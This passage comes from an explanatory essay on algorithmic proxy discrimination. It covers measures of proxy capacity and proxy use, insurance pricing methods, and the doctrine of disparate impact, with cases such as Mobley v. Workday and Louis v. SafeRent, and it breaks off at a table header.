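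The two accounts disagree about what race is. Hellman begins by assuming that the variable and the trait are separate. She recognises that some philosophers think features such as neighbourhood or income partly make up what it is to be Black in America, but she considers the dispute mostly unimportant in practice, because a court should treat the decision as racial whether the variable is a proxy for race or part of it. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* treats that dispute as central. Officials have long used ancestry, birthplace and similar facts to decide who belonged to which race, as the Supreme Court did in the 1920s when it ruled that an immigrant from India was not white and so could not become a citizen. If such facts helped define the racial categories, a developer cannot make them neutral by removing the influence of race.

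Hellman and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* also disagree about how history matters. For Hellman, a history of discrimination matters only insofar as it affects what using the variable expresses today. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* treats history as central to deciding whether a variable is racial at all, and faults the majority in *Rice* for setting it aside. Hellman gives judges a test they could write into an opinion, although many would reject her theory of why discrimination is wrong. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* offers no comparable test, so a developer who accepted its argument would still have to decide which variables to keep.

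## How can one measure whether a variable is a proxy?

Whichever definition of "proxy" a court adopts, someone has to show how closely the variable follows the protected attribute and whether it affected the decision. The first is a question of proxy capacity and the second of proxy use, a distinction that Weerts and colleagues took from Tschantz's *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022). Capacity is easier to measure because the tester needs only each person's group and value of the variable, and can ignore the model.

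### Mutual information

The usual general-purpose measure of capacity is mutual information, the amount by which learning one fact reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In the two-district city, a person picked at random is equally likely to belong to group A or group B, so the uncertainty about their group is one bit. Knowing their district changes the chances to 80% and 20%, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The district therefore carries about 0.28 bits of information about the group.

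The formula gives the same answer directly from the counts:

I(X;Z) = Σ p(x,z) log₂ [p(x,z) / (p(x) p(z))]

Here X is the variable, Z is the group, and the sum covers every combination of the two. If district and group were unrelated, each of the four combinations would contain 25% of the city. Two actually contain 40% each and the other two 10% each, so the sum is 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or 0.278 bits. A score of zero means the variable and the group are unrelated. With two equal groups, the maximum is one bit.

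### A ceiling set by law

Swisher proposed in September 2026 that the law presume discrimination if the mutual information between a model's output and any protected attribute exceeds a ceiling. Because the test applies to the output, a plaintiff would not have to work out which of a hundred inputs caused the disparity. As an example, Swisher suggests a ceiling of 0.1 bits, or 10% of the total uncertainty about the attribute if it has more than two groups. The lender in the two-district city would be well over the 0.1-bit ceiling, since its decisions follow the district exactly and so carry the same 0.28 bits.

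Legislators would enact the ceiling, and agencies and courts would adjust it with experience. Swisher concedes that any number would be somewhat arbitrary, but points out that the same is true of the four-fifths rule, the US guideline that treats an adverse impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. A firm above the ceiling would have to show that it had a compelling interest and that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

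A ceiling of 0.1 bits would catch far fewer disparities than the four-fifths rule. Suppose two groups are the same size and a model approves 65% of one and 35% of the other. The adverse impact ratio is 0.54, but the mutual information is only about 0.07 bits. The two tests diverge more when a model rejects most people. If a hiring tool advances one white applicant in ten and no Black applicants, the mutual information is only about 0.05 bits, because nearly everyone in both groups gets the same answer. To match the four-fifths rule at approval rates of 50% and 40%, the ceiling would have to be about 0.007 bits. A single ceiling is therefore unlikely to work for both mortgages and competitive jobs.

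The measure also doesn't account for why the output follows the group. The lender would score 0.28 bits and have to rebut the presumption even if people in district 2 had fallen behind on their loans only because a factory closed. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) proposes a different standard that relies less on a universal number. It would use a regression to measure a tool's total "proxy power" and require the tool to have less than the available alternatives, though lawmakers could add a cap.

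### What an average misses

Mutual information is an average over the whole population, so it can be tiny for a variable that reveals a few people's protected attribute with certainty. Suppose that half of a lender's applicants are women, and that 2% of the women and none of the men attended a women's college. Attendance carries only about 0.01 bits of information about sex, because it barely helps predict the sex of the 99% of applicants who did not attend. But a model that lowers applicants' scores for attending those colleges would lower only women's scores.

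The 1994 census data contain a weaker proxy. Knowing a person's relationship to the head of the household removes only about 0.39 of the 0.92 bits of uncertainty about their sex, even though the possible entries include "husband" and "wife".

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that looks for the most revealing part of a variable. Sharma works at the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods. The tester divides the variable into regions, which are single values for a category such as occupation, or bands for a number such as age. The test flags the variable if group members make up at least a share T of the people in any region:

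T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

In this formula, π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the strength of evidence that the tester requires. In a region of strength B, the odds that a person belongs to the group are B times the odds in the whole population. If B is 19, T is 0.95 for a group that makes up half the population and about 0.37 for a group that makes up 3%. Sharma adjusts for group size because a flat threshold of 0.95 would make proxies for small groups very hard to find. Under that threshold, a region would have to multiply the odds by about 614 for the 3% group.

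This test and mutual information can rank variables in opposite orders. At B = 19, the test flags the women's colleges but not the district, where the largest share is 80% and the odds rise only fourfold. The result therefore depends heavily on B, which Sharma leaves the firm to choose, and a lender has a commercial reason to choose a high value. One suggestion is to calibrate B against variables that lenders and regulators already accept, such as credit scores, although that would build current practice into the standard. The result also depends on the size of the regions. If each region contained one person, some region would always be 100% group members, so Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval.

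Sharma first tried the test on simulated data for 10,000 people, a fifth of them in the group. The first variable rose steadily with group membership, the second had a pocket of group members in the middle of its range, and the third had a revealing value that only 1% of people held. When all three had a true strength of 19, the test gave them similar average scores of 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74. Mutual information was more than twenty times higher for the first variable than for the third, and ordinary correlation was close to zero for the second. But all three average scores were below the threshold of 0.83, so the test would tend to miss a proxy of the strength it was set to find. At about twice that strength, all three scores passed the threshold.

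On the 1994 census data, with B at 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male, and "wife" and domestic work in private households as proxies for being female. Women made up 94% of the 242 domestic workers. The test also flagged several countries of birth as proxies for race. Mutual information did badly here, giving birth in the United States a higher score for the category "Asian or Pacific Islander" than birth in China, India or Vietnam, though only 1% of the US-born people belonged to it. However, when a group is small, the test's flag can overstate how much a variable reveals. The test flagged birth in the Dominican Republic for the category "other race". Being born there greatly raises the odds of belonging to that category, but only 20% of the people born there did.

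Lenders usually drop a variable they judge to be a proxy. Sharma proposes correcting the variable instead, by adding to each person's value an amount calculated from their other data, so that no region stands out. In California census data from 2018, low education was a proxy for "some other race" at B = 3. One version of the correction cut the largest share of group members in any region from 29% to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that the income model would have lost without education.

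A flexible enough model could undo this repair. The correction depends only on the person's other data, which the model also receives, so the model could work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. Sharma's experiments do not rule this out, because they measured the proxy capacity of the corrected variable on its own.

### Looking inside the model

Measuring proxy use means examining the model as well as the data. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) counts a calculation inside the model as proxy use only if it is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the output.

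They use imaginary banks in a segregated city to explain why one must look inside the program. One bank accepts applicants from one mostly white ZIP code and one mostly Black one. Its inputs could reveal race, but its rule does not separate people by race, so there is no proxy use. Another bank favours white ZIP codes but hides this by also offering loans to people in Black ZIP codes who have shown little interest in borrowing. Its offers no longer differ by race, so a comparison of outcomes would find no disparity, but the program still contains a step that sorts applicants by race and affects who gets an offer.

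Datta and colleagues measure the association between a calculation in the program and the protected attribute by dividing their mutual information by their joint uncertainty. This gives 0.16 for the district in the two-district city. To measure influence, they replace one person's result for the calculation with that of another person chosen at random, hold everything else fixed, and count how often the decision changes. In the two-district city it changes half the time. Their algorithm checks every calculation in the program and reports those that exceed a chosen threshold on both measures. A person then decides whether each use is acceptable. For example, in a model trained on 125 Japanese credit applications without gender, the first question was whether the applicant had a job. The answer was associated with gender, but the researchers thought a lender might justify using it as a business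 necessity.

The approach can identify the exact step that causes concern, which an outcome comparison cannot do. In a model trained on the census data without sex, it showed that the first split used relationship status, which largely encoded sex. The main drawback is that the tester needs the program itself, which an outside plaintiff may struggle to get. Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four seemingly reasonable requirements, so they base theirs on the program's text. Two programs that make identical decisions can therefore get different results, and a developer could rewrite the code to evade the test. Their 2017 software handled decision trees and linear models but not deep neural networks. A follow-up, *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapts the two conditions to linear regression.

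### Predictive power borrowed from the group

Neither condition explains why a variable is useful to the model, which is central to Prince and Schwarcz's definition. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) addresses this with regression, which estimates the effect of each variable while holding the others fixed. The tester predicts the target twice, first without the protected attribute and then with it. If the variable's effect shrinks the second time, some of its predictive power in the first regression came from its correlation with the attribute.

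Two of the explanations for the two-district city illustrate this. In the first, 90% of group A and 60% of group B repay, wherever they live. In the second, 90% of people in district 1 and 60% in district 2 repay, whatever their group.

| | Group matters, district does not | District matters, group does not |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment in district 1 | 84% | 90% |
| Repayment in district 2 | 66% | 60% |
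| Effect of district, without group in the regression | 18 points | 30 points |
| Effect of district, with group in the regression | 0 points | 30 points |

In the first case, all of the district's predictive power came from its correlation with the group, and in the second, none of it did. Real variables usually fall somewhere in between. Pope and Sydnor propose estimating the model with the protected attribute included, then making predictions as if everyone had the average value of it. This keeps the district's own effect and removes the part that came from the group. They illustrate the method with data from a US programme that selects unemployed people for help in finding work, and report that it reduces accuracy less than banning the suspect variables does. But the developer has to use the protected attribute in training, which many firms avoid on legal advice.

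The method cannot detect a bad target. In the debt-collector version of the example, the results would look like the second case and the district would pass.

The US Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy, as Sharma describes it, covers only the extreme case, where a variable is associated with the group and predicts the target solely because of that association. By this definition, the district is a proxy in the first case but not in the second. Sharma objects that this makes a variable's status depend on the target, so the same variable could be a proxy in a model of repayment but not in a model of fraud.

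This dependence is inconvenient for a lender that wants to approve its columns once and use them in every model, but it seems unavoidable, because why a variable is useful depends on what it is used to predict. The word "solely" is a bigger weakness. "Husband" identifies men almost perfectly, but it may also predict repayment because a husband often has a spouse with a second income. If it does, it is not a proxy for sex under this definition, however much of its predictive power comes from sex.

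### Insurance premiums

Insurance researchers have gone furthest in measuring the effect of proxies in money. Suppose that women cost an insurer $100 a year in claims and men cost $200, that half of the customers are women, and that women make up 80% of part-time workers and 20% of everyone else. An insurer that ignores sex but uses working hours will charge part-time workers $120 and others $180. Actuaries call this the "unaware" price. In this example, working hours don't affect claims once sex is known, so the whole $60 gap comes from their correlation with sex. The "discrimination-free" price averages the costs for women and men using their shares of all customers, which gives $150 for everyone. The difference between the two prices is the effect of the proxy, which here lowers the price by $30 for part-time workers and raises it by $30 for everyone else.

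Recent papers build on this comparison. In *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026) adapt methods for measuring how strongly a model's output responds to its inputs, so that insurers can judge whether proxy discrimination is large enough to matter. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) instead adjusts the probabilities behind the premium to make the premium insensitive to the protected attribute. In one of its examples, the resulting premium rises with risky behaviour until it exceeds the best estimate for men, the riskier group. Removing the influence of sex therefore does not always produce a price between those for women and men.

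Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, measure how much the mix of protected groups differs between the classes into which an insurer sorts its customers. This capacity score ignores what each class pays. They prove that the score has a minimum value if everyone is to pay exactly the price of their own risk. To get below that minimum, an insurer has to merge people with different risks, which moves some premiums away from cost. They also show that two sets of classes with the same score can require very different departures from cost to achieve the same result for the protected groups, so a regulator cannot work out what a remedy will cost from the score alone.

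Regulators in Colorado and New York have started to specify such tests. Huang and Hooker (2026) argue in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that the standard version has a statistical flaw. It treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices, and so overstates the uncertainty about how much an effect changes between them. They tested both versions on car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois for one standard driver across different ZIP codes. The standard formula flagged none of the companies, while the corrected formula found a statistically significant change for all 34. For 16, the change also exceeded 10%, a threshold the researchers chose. They present the results as an illustration because the data describe ZIP codes rather than individuals and the industry disputes the measure of risk.

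Pope and Sydnor predict the real outcome, whereas Huang and Hooker predict the price the algorithm sets, and the correction does not fix this difference. If the regression fully captured how a blind algorithm sets its prices, adding race could not change any of the effects, even if a variable were useful to the insurer only because it revealed race. The lender in the two-district city would pass whatever the explanation, because the district accounts for every decision it makes. A change in the effect can therefore show that race is related to something missing from the auditor's regression, but the lack of a change does not show that the variable isn't a proxy.

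### Missing labels and combinations of variables

All of these tests require somebody to know or estimate each person's protected attribute, at least during testing. Swisher argues that a firm can usually calculate mutual information from the data it used to train the model, but a firm that never recorded race can't. Some researchers are looking for ways to avoid this problem. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), for example, uses records that obscure each person's true attribute to protect privacy. More often, testers estimate the attribute from other information.

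Estimating group membership can distort the results. Suppose that group members make up 95% of a region, and that the estimate gives every member a 90% chance of belonging to the group and every non-member a 10% chance. The region will appear to be only 86% group members, and Sharma's test at B = 19 will miss it unless the tester lowers the threshold. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem if the tested variable was also used in the estimate, as happens when a lender tests ZIP codes using BISG, which estimates race from surname and address. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines how estimated race also biases the disparity measured by regression tests. This matters for regulation because Colorado's 2023 draft rule would require life insurers to test for racial disparities every year.

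Testing one variable at a time also misses proxies formed by combinations of variables. Each of the ten weak facts in the earlier example carries only about 0.03 bits of information about the group, so none would come close to being flagged alone, however much they reveal together. Sharma acknowledges this limit and relies on separate checks for disparate impact to catch them. Datta and colleagues' software can find some combinations, but it misses a large number of separate calculations that each have a weak influence.

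Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. A hundred variables form 4,950 pairs, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 250 of them even if none was related to the group. Weerts and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the inputs together. It should be the same type as the model under test, so that it can find the same patterns. This detects combinations without testing each one, but it measures only capacity, and with enough inputs the second model will nearly always succeed. Swisher's measure also covers combinations, because it uses the final output, but it cannot identify which inputs the developer should change.

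## How is a disparate impact claim proved against a model?

Under US law, a plaintiff alleging disparate impact has to show that a model's decisions disadvantaged one group more than others. She does not have to prove that any of the model's inputs is a proxy, and the reasons for the gap matter mainly when the defendant tries to justify it. The claim has three steps, which Congress wrote into employment law in 1991. The Justice Department took a narrower view of such claims in June 2026, but private plaintiffs still use the same steps.

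### The three steps

The steps grew out of *Griggs*. Duke Power required a high-school diploma, and later passing scores on two general aptitude tests, for all but its lowest-paid jobs. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired without diplomas before the rule continued to do the same work well. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the Black workers because Congress had aimed the statute at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

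In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made these cases harder to win by requiring plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity and letting employers defend it without proving that they needed it. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 kept the first rule and reversed the second. A plaintiff must now prove that the employer uses "a particular employment practice" that causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

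Age claims follow different rules because Congress did not extend the 1991 changes to the age discrimination statute. An employer can defend a practice by proving that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, and the plaintiff cannot then win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

None of these steps depends on whether the model received the protected attribute. Workday, the software company that Derek Mobley sued, says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", in a statement reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). That would help Workday against a claim of intentional discrimination, but it is not a defense to disparate impact, since Duke Power's tests did not ask about race either.

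### The stricter causation rule for housing

The Supreme Court extended disparate impact to housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Texas agency awarded tax credits to developers of low-income housing. It approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed homes in areas with the fewest white residents, but only 37.4% in areas with the most. A Dallas non-profit argued that this kept Black tenants out of the suburbs.

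The Court accepted that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims but attached a "robust causality requirement". Besides showing a racial imbalance, the plaintiff must identify a policy of the defendant's that caused it, so that defendants are not held liable for disparities they did not create. When the case went back to the trial court, the non-profit lost because it had challenged the agency's use of discretion in general without isolating a specific practice.

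How this applies to a model depends on what "create" means. The better reading is that the policy must cause the difference in who gets the home or the loan, even if it did not cause the inequality behind that difference. Duke Power did not create the gap in schooling in North Carolina, and it still lost. On this reading, if people in district 2 fell behind on their loans because a factory closed, a mortgage lender could not defeat a claim just by arguing that the factory created the disparity and its model only recorded it. If that defence worked, very few disparate impact claims would succeed.

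### Measuring the disparity

If a hiring tool reviews 200 white and 200 Black applicants and advances 100 white and 70 Black applicants to interview, the selection rates are 50% and 35%. The adverse impact ratio is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. That is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold in the federal guidelines on employee selection, which is a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies that courts don't have to follow.

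Courts usually also want to know whether chance could explain the gap. The standard test divides the gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of the gaps that chance alone would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the overall selection rate, 42.5%. The standard error is 4.9 percentage points, so the gap of 15 points is about three standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 400. The Supreme Court has suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard errors is suspicious, and many courts treat two as the threshold.

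The ratio and the test agree in this example, but they can disagree in either direction.

| Applicants in each group | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Adverse impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 (50%) | 70 (35%) | 0.70 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 10 (50%) | 7 (35%) | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 (50%) | 9,600 (48%) | 0.96 | 4.0 |

With 20 applicants in each group, the tool fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap could easily be due to chance. With 20,000 in each group, the gap is small but almost certainly real. The guidelines warn against relying on a low ratio from small numbers, and they allow a smaller difference to count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

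The third row matters most for software that many employers share. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in Mobley's case, citing a Workday witness, put the number of applications submitted through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 at more than 356 million. At that volume, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point would pass the significance test, so the argument would be over how large a gap should have to be to matter legally.

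Adding up results across employers can also hide a disparity. If one employer's tool advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, and another's does the reverse, the combined ratio is 1.0, although the first employer's is 0.6. Sellers describes Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass an audit of its overall results while systematically screening out Black applicants. Combined results can also show a disparity that no single employer has, if Black applicants apply more often to employers that reject nearly everybody. Like the tests for proxies, all these calculations need each applicant's race or an estimate of it.

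### Can a plaintiff name the practice?

Once the plaintiff has shown a disparity, she has to attribute it to a particular practice. Swisher thinks disparate impact doctrine fails for models at this step. If a model uses a hundred features, some correlated with race, the disparity may come from how they interact rather than from any single feature. Even if the plaintiff can single out a feature such as ZIP code, the employer can reply that it predicts something legitimate, such as commuting time. Swisher draws here on Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), the article that began much of the legal debate.

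By contrast, Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that the plaintiff need not look inside the model, because the whole model is the practice being challenged. They contrast such a model with the managers in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotions. Wal-Mart had left those decisions to thousands of local managers, and the women could not show that the managers had used their discretion in a common way. A model applies the same criteria to everyone. An expert can run it on a set of applicants, change one input, and run it again, which nobody can do with a manager. Language models add some randomness, but Kim and Eisler cite a study in which several language models scored about 361,000 résumés and the disparities by race and sex were stable.

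Kim and Eisler have the better argument on this point, at least in employment. They could also have relied on a clause in the 1991 Act that covers Swisher's example. If the plaintiff shows that the elements of a decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the process as one practice. An employer might answer that a model's elements can be separated, because an expert can remove a feature and rerun the model. But the workers in *Griggs* did not have to show which questions on the aptitude tests Black applicants got wrong. The practice was the test as a whole, and a model's score is much like a test score. The Fair Housing Act has no clause like the one in the 1991 Act, so the problem may be more serious for tenants and borrowers.

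At the second step, proving business necessity, employers have long defended tests by showing that scores correlate with performance at work, without explaining why each question works. Kim and Eisler are therefore less convincing when they argue that a company will struggle at this step if its own engineers cannot explain the model. Barocas and Selbst worried that this defence would be too easy for models, because they are built to predict their target and usually do. A plaintiff's best reply is often to attack the target. If the model learned from supervisors' biased ratings, predicting those ratings well does not prove that it finds good workers. Employers also have performance records only for the people they hired, so they can't easily show how the rejected applicants would have done.

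Few disparate impact claims against models have succeeded, even though the law appears to suit them well. Kim and Eisler argue that this is because plaintiffs lack information. Applicants often don't know that a model assessed them, and those who do know see only their own result, not the figures for each group. Kim and Eisler would let testers submit applications from invented people, as courts have long allowed in housing cases. They would also require employers, lenders and landlords to report outcomes by protected group, and give regulators a right to demand the aggregate results.

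### *Mobley v. Workday*

Mobley's case, which began in February 2023, is the most advanced test of these arguments. He and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. One of their theories is that the tools learn from employers' existing workforces and so reproduce their make-up, which Workday disputes. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race.

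In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed without requiring the plaintiffs to name a feature. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join in an age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats the use of Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy", even though employers could give its recommendations different weight. The court can therefore decide for all the applicants at once whether the system has a disparate impact on older applicants.

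Kim and Eisler cite this as proof that a model is the kind of practice missing in *Wal-Mart*. But the judge applied a lenient standard, close to asking whether the allegations were plausible, and the only immediate effect was that other applicants would be notified of the case. More than 15,000 applicants have since joined.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring their race, sex, age and disability claims as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it has three features rather than a single system. Two companies built them, they were trained on different data, and each employer can switch them on, configure them or ignore them. Workday also argues that, for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that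 any of these features scored them. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools caused a disparity.

The problem of naming the practice has therefore returned in a different form. The plaintiffs must still show that the tools work similarly enough across hundreds of employers to count as one practice, although nobody is asking which of a hundred features caused the disparity. Kim and Eisler's answer works well for one model at one firm, but less well for a product that behaves differently for each customer.

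Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This would be strong evidence that the features made no difference if it held for applicants generally, but it comes from the declarations of a few people who had been rejected almost everywhere. A proper comparison would use all applicants' outcomes, by group, at both kinds of employer, and the plaintiffs do not have those records.

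### Why the plaintiffs lack data

Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday give the plaintiffs the data from its own bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the data. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' records of applicants, because Workday has no legal right to obtain them on demand, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The plaintiffs did obtain Workday's reports to the government on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they received do not include it.

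These rulings support Kim and Eisler's view that access to data is the main obstacle. But privilege law and disclosure rules kept the data from the plaintiffs, which weakens the distinction Kim and Eisler draw between informational and legal barriers. They call legal barriers secondary, but in this case those barriers may decide the outcome. Swisher warns that the privilege ruling gives firms a reason to run every bias test through their lawyers, and Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend doing so.

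### Suing the vendor or the user

According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that it only supplies software and that its customers decided whom to reject. The federal employment statutes apply to employers, employment agencies and their agents, so the plaintiffs had to fit Workday into one of those categories. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court rejected the claim that Workday is an employment agency, since it does not recruit candidates, but accepted that it could be an agent. An agent here is someone to whom an employer delegates part of its traditional role. The plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that customers delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday's tools.

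California law goes further. In June 2026 Lin held that Workday could be directly liable under the state's employment discrimination statute for what it did on employers' behalf, even if the employers were not liable. The statute could also protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. The ruling also left in place a claim that the tools infer disability from signs such as medical leave, but Lin decided only that the plaintiff had permission to add those allegations, not whether they were true.

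Three other cases show plaintiffs choosing different defendants.

| Case | What the software did | Who was sued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Matched and ranked job applicants | Vendor | Disparate impact claims continue; class hearing in March 2027 |
| *Louis v. SafeRent* | Scored prospective tenants | Vendor | Settled in 2024 |
| *Huskey v. State Farm* | Helped process home insurance claims | User | One housing claim survived in 2023; two did not |
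| *Harper v. Sirius XM* | Screened job applicants | User | No ruling reported |

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, lost an apartment because of a low score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She and others alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who paid with housing vouchers. It included debts unrelated to rent but left out the voucher, which would have covered most of the rent. The plaintiffs challenged the score as a whole and named an obvious alternative, counting the voucher. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions. In 2023 the court allowed the main housing claims against SafeRent to continue, and in 2024 it approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing but agreed not to score voucher holders for five years unless an independent body had validated the score. Because the case settled, no court ruled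 on whether SafeRent had broken the law.

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued her insurer, State Farm, but not the companies that supplied its software. She alleged that State Farm's automated tools subjected Black customers' claims to more checks and delays. Her lawyers had no access to State Farm's records, so they relied on a survey of about 800 policyholders. The court found this enough for her claim to proceed under the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers services connected with housing, but dismissed her claims under two other sections. The case shows that plaintiffs can sometimes gather their own statistics, though customers are much easier to survey than rejected applicants.

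Arshon Harper, a Black job applicant, sued Sirius XM over screening software made by another company, iCIMS. His complaint alleges both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Swisher's September 2026 account describes the complaint but mentions no ruling.

Suing the employer that uses the model is legally simpler than suing the vendor, because an employer is responsible for the methods it chooses, including those it buys. The employer also has the outcome records that the plaintiffs in *Mobley* could not get. One judgment against a vendor such as Workday could affect applicants to hundreds of employers, but the plaintiffs would have to prove that the product worked in a common way for all of them.

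### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The third step requires a better alternative. Kim and Eisler say this requirement was nearly meaningless for human decisions, because nobody can propose a redesign of how a manager thinks. With a model, the alternative can be concrete, because a developer can drop a feature, add training data or use a simpler method, and then measure the difference.

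Such alternatives often exist because many models can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for a job that 50 people in each group can do, and two models each advance 100 of the 200 applicants.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants advanced | 59 | 51 |
| Black applicants advanced | 41 | 49 |
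| Capable people among those advanced | 85 | 85 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The employer gets 85 capable people either way, so it has no business reason to prefer the first model. A developer can look for models like the second by training many versions with different random starting points, settings and inputs, or by penalising disparity during training. Black, Koepke and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that suitable alternatives will often be available because of multiplicity.

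*Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that, for a fixed set of past applicants, someone can almost always find a less discriminatory alternative in hindsight, because a flexible enough rule can fit those particular people. The alternative may not do better on the next applicants, so both sides should compare models on data that neither model was trained on.

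Laufer and colleagues also show that only some combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible. If 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants could do the job by the employer's measure, a model that selected both groups at the same rate would make at least 20 mistakes in 200, so its accuracy could not exceed 90%. An employer could use that limit to explain the disparity of a model that was 95% accurate, but not of one that was 85% accurate. Finding the best alternative is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case. And an alternative that serves the firm equally well may leave its customers worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group. Laufer and colleagues do not think these limits excuse firms from searching for alternatives, and they suggest practical ways round them.

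The search is much harder for plaintiffs, who usually have neither the training data nor the money to build a rival to a commercial model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for them to prove that a better model exists without building it. In this method, every possible model is a point on a graph of prediction error against disparity. The lowest error achievable at each level of disparity forms a curve, called the Pareto frontier. A model on the curve can reduce its disparity only by making worse predictions. If the defendant's model lies well above the curve, another model could improve on its error or its disparity without worsening the other.

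Tracing the curve for a large model would normally require training many large models. Cen and colleagues derive a formula for how the curve shifts as models and data sets grow. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models, fits the formula to them, and extrapolates to the size of the defendant's model. She needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the defendant's model and its training set. The defendant would have to supply most of this, but would not have to hand over the model.

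The formula gives an upper bound on the lowest achievable error, which makes it more useful to plaintiffs than to defendants. If the defendant's model has a higher error than the bound, a better model should exist, but an error at or below the bound doesn't rule one out. The method still worked in simulations where the data violated some of its assumptions, but those experiments were small and used synthetic data. It also measures performance by cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions, and an employer could say that it cares about something else, such as how long people stay in the job.

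The 1991 Act also requires that the employer refuse to adopt the alternative, which is hard to show when the plaintiff has offered only a point on a graph. A court might accept the curve as a reason to order the defendant to search for an alternative, or to give the plaintiff's expert access to the model. But under the text of the statute, the plaintiff would probably still have to offer a practice that the employer could use.

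## Where can such a claim still be brought in 2026?

The three-step claim needs a statute that recognises disparate impact and lets the injured person sue. In employment, that is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the statute at issue in *Griggs*. Other fields have their own statutes, some of which do not allow the claim. Federal agencies can also enforce several of these laws, but since April 2025 they have largely stopped using disparate impact. Congress has not repealed the claim, and the Supreme Court has not overruled the decisions that recognise it. Reports that the doctrine is dead mostly concern the agencies' retreat, and Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), written by a law firm for employers, warns that such reports confuse enforcement priorities with governing law.

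| Field | Private disparate impact claim under federal law | Federal agencies | Examples of state law |
|---|---|---|---|
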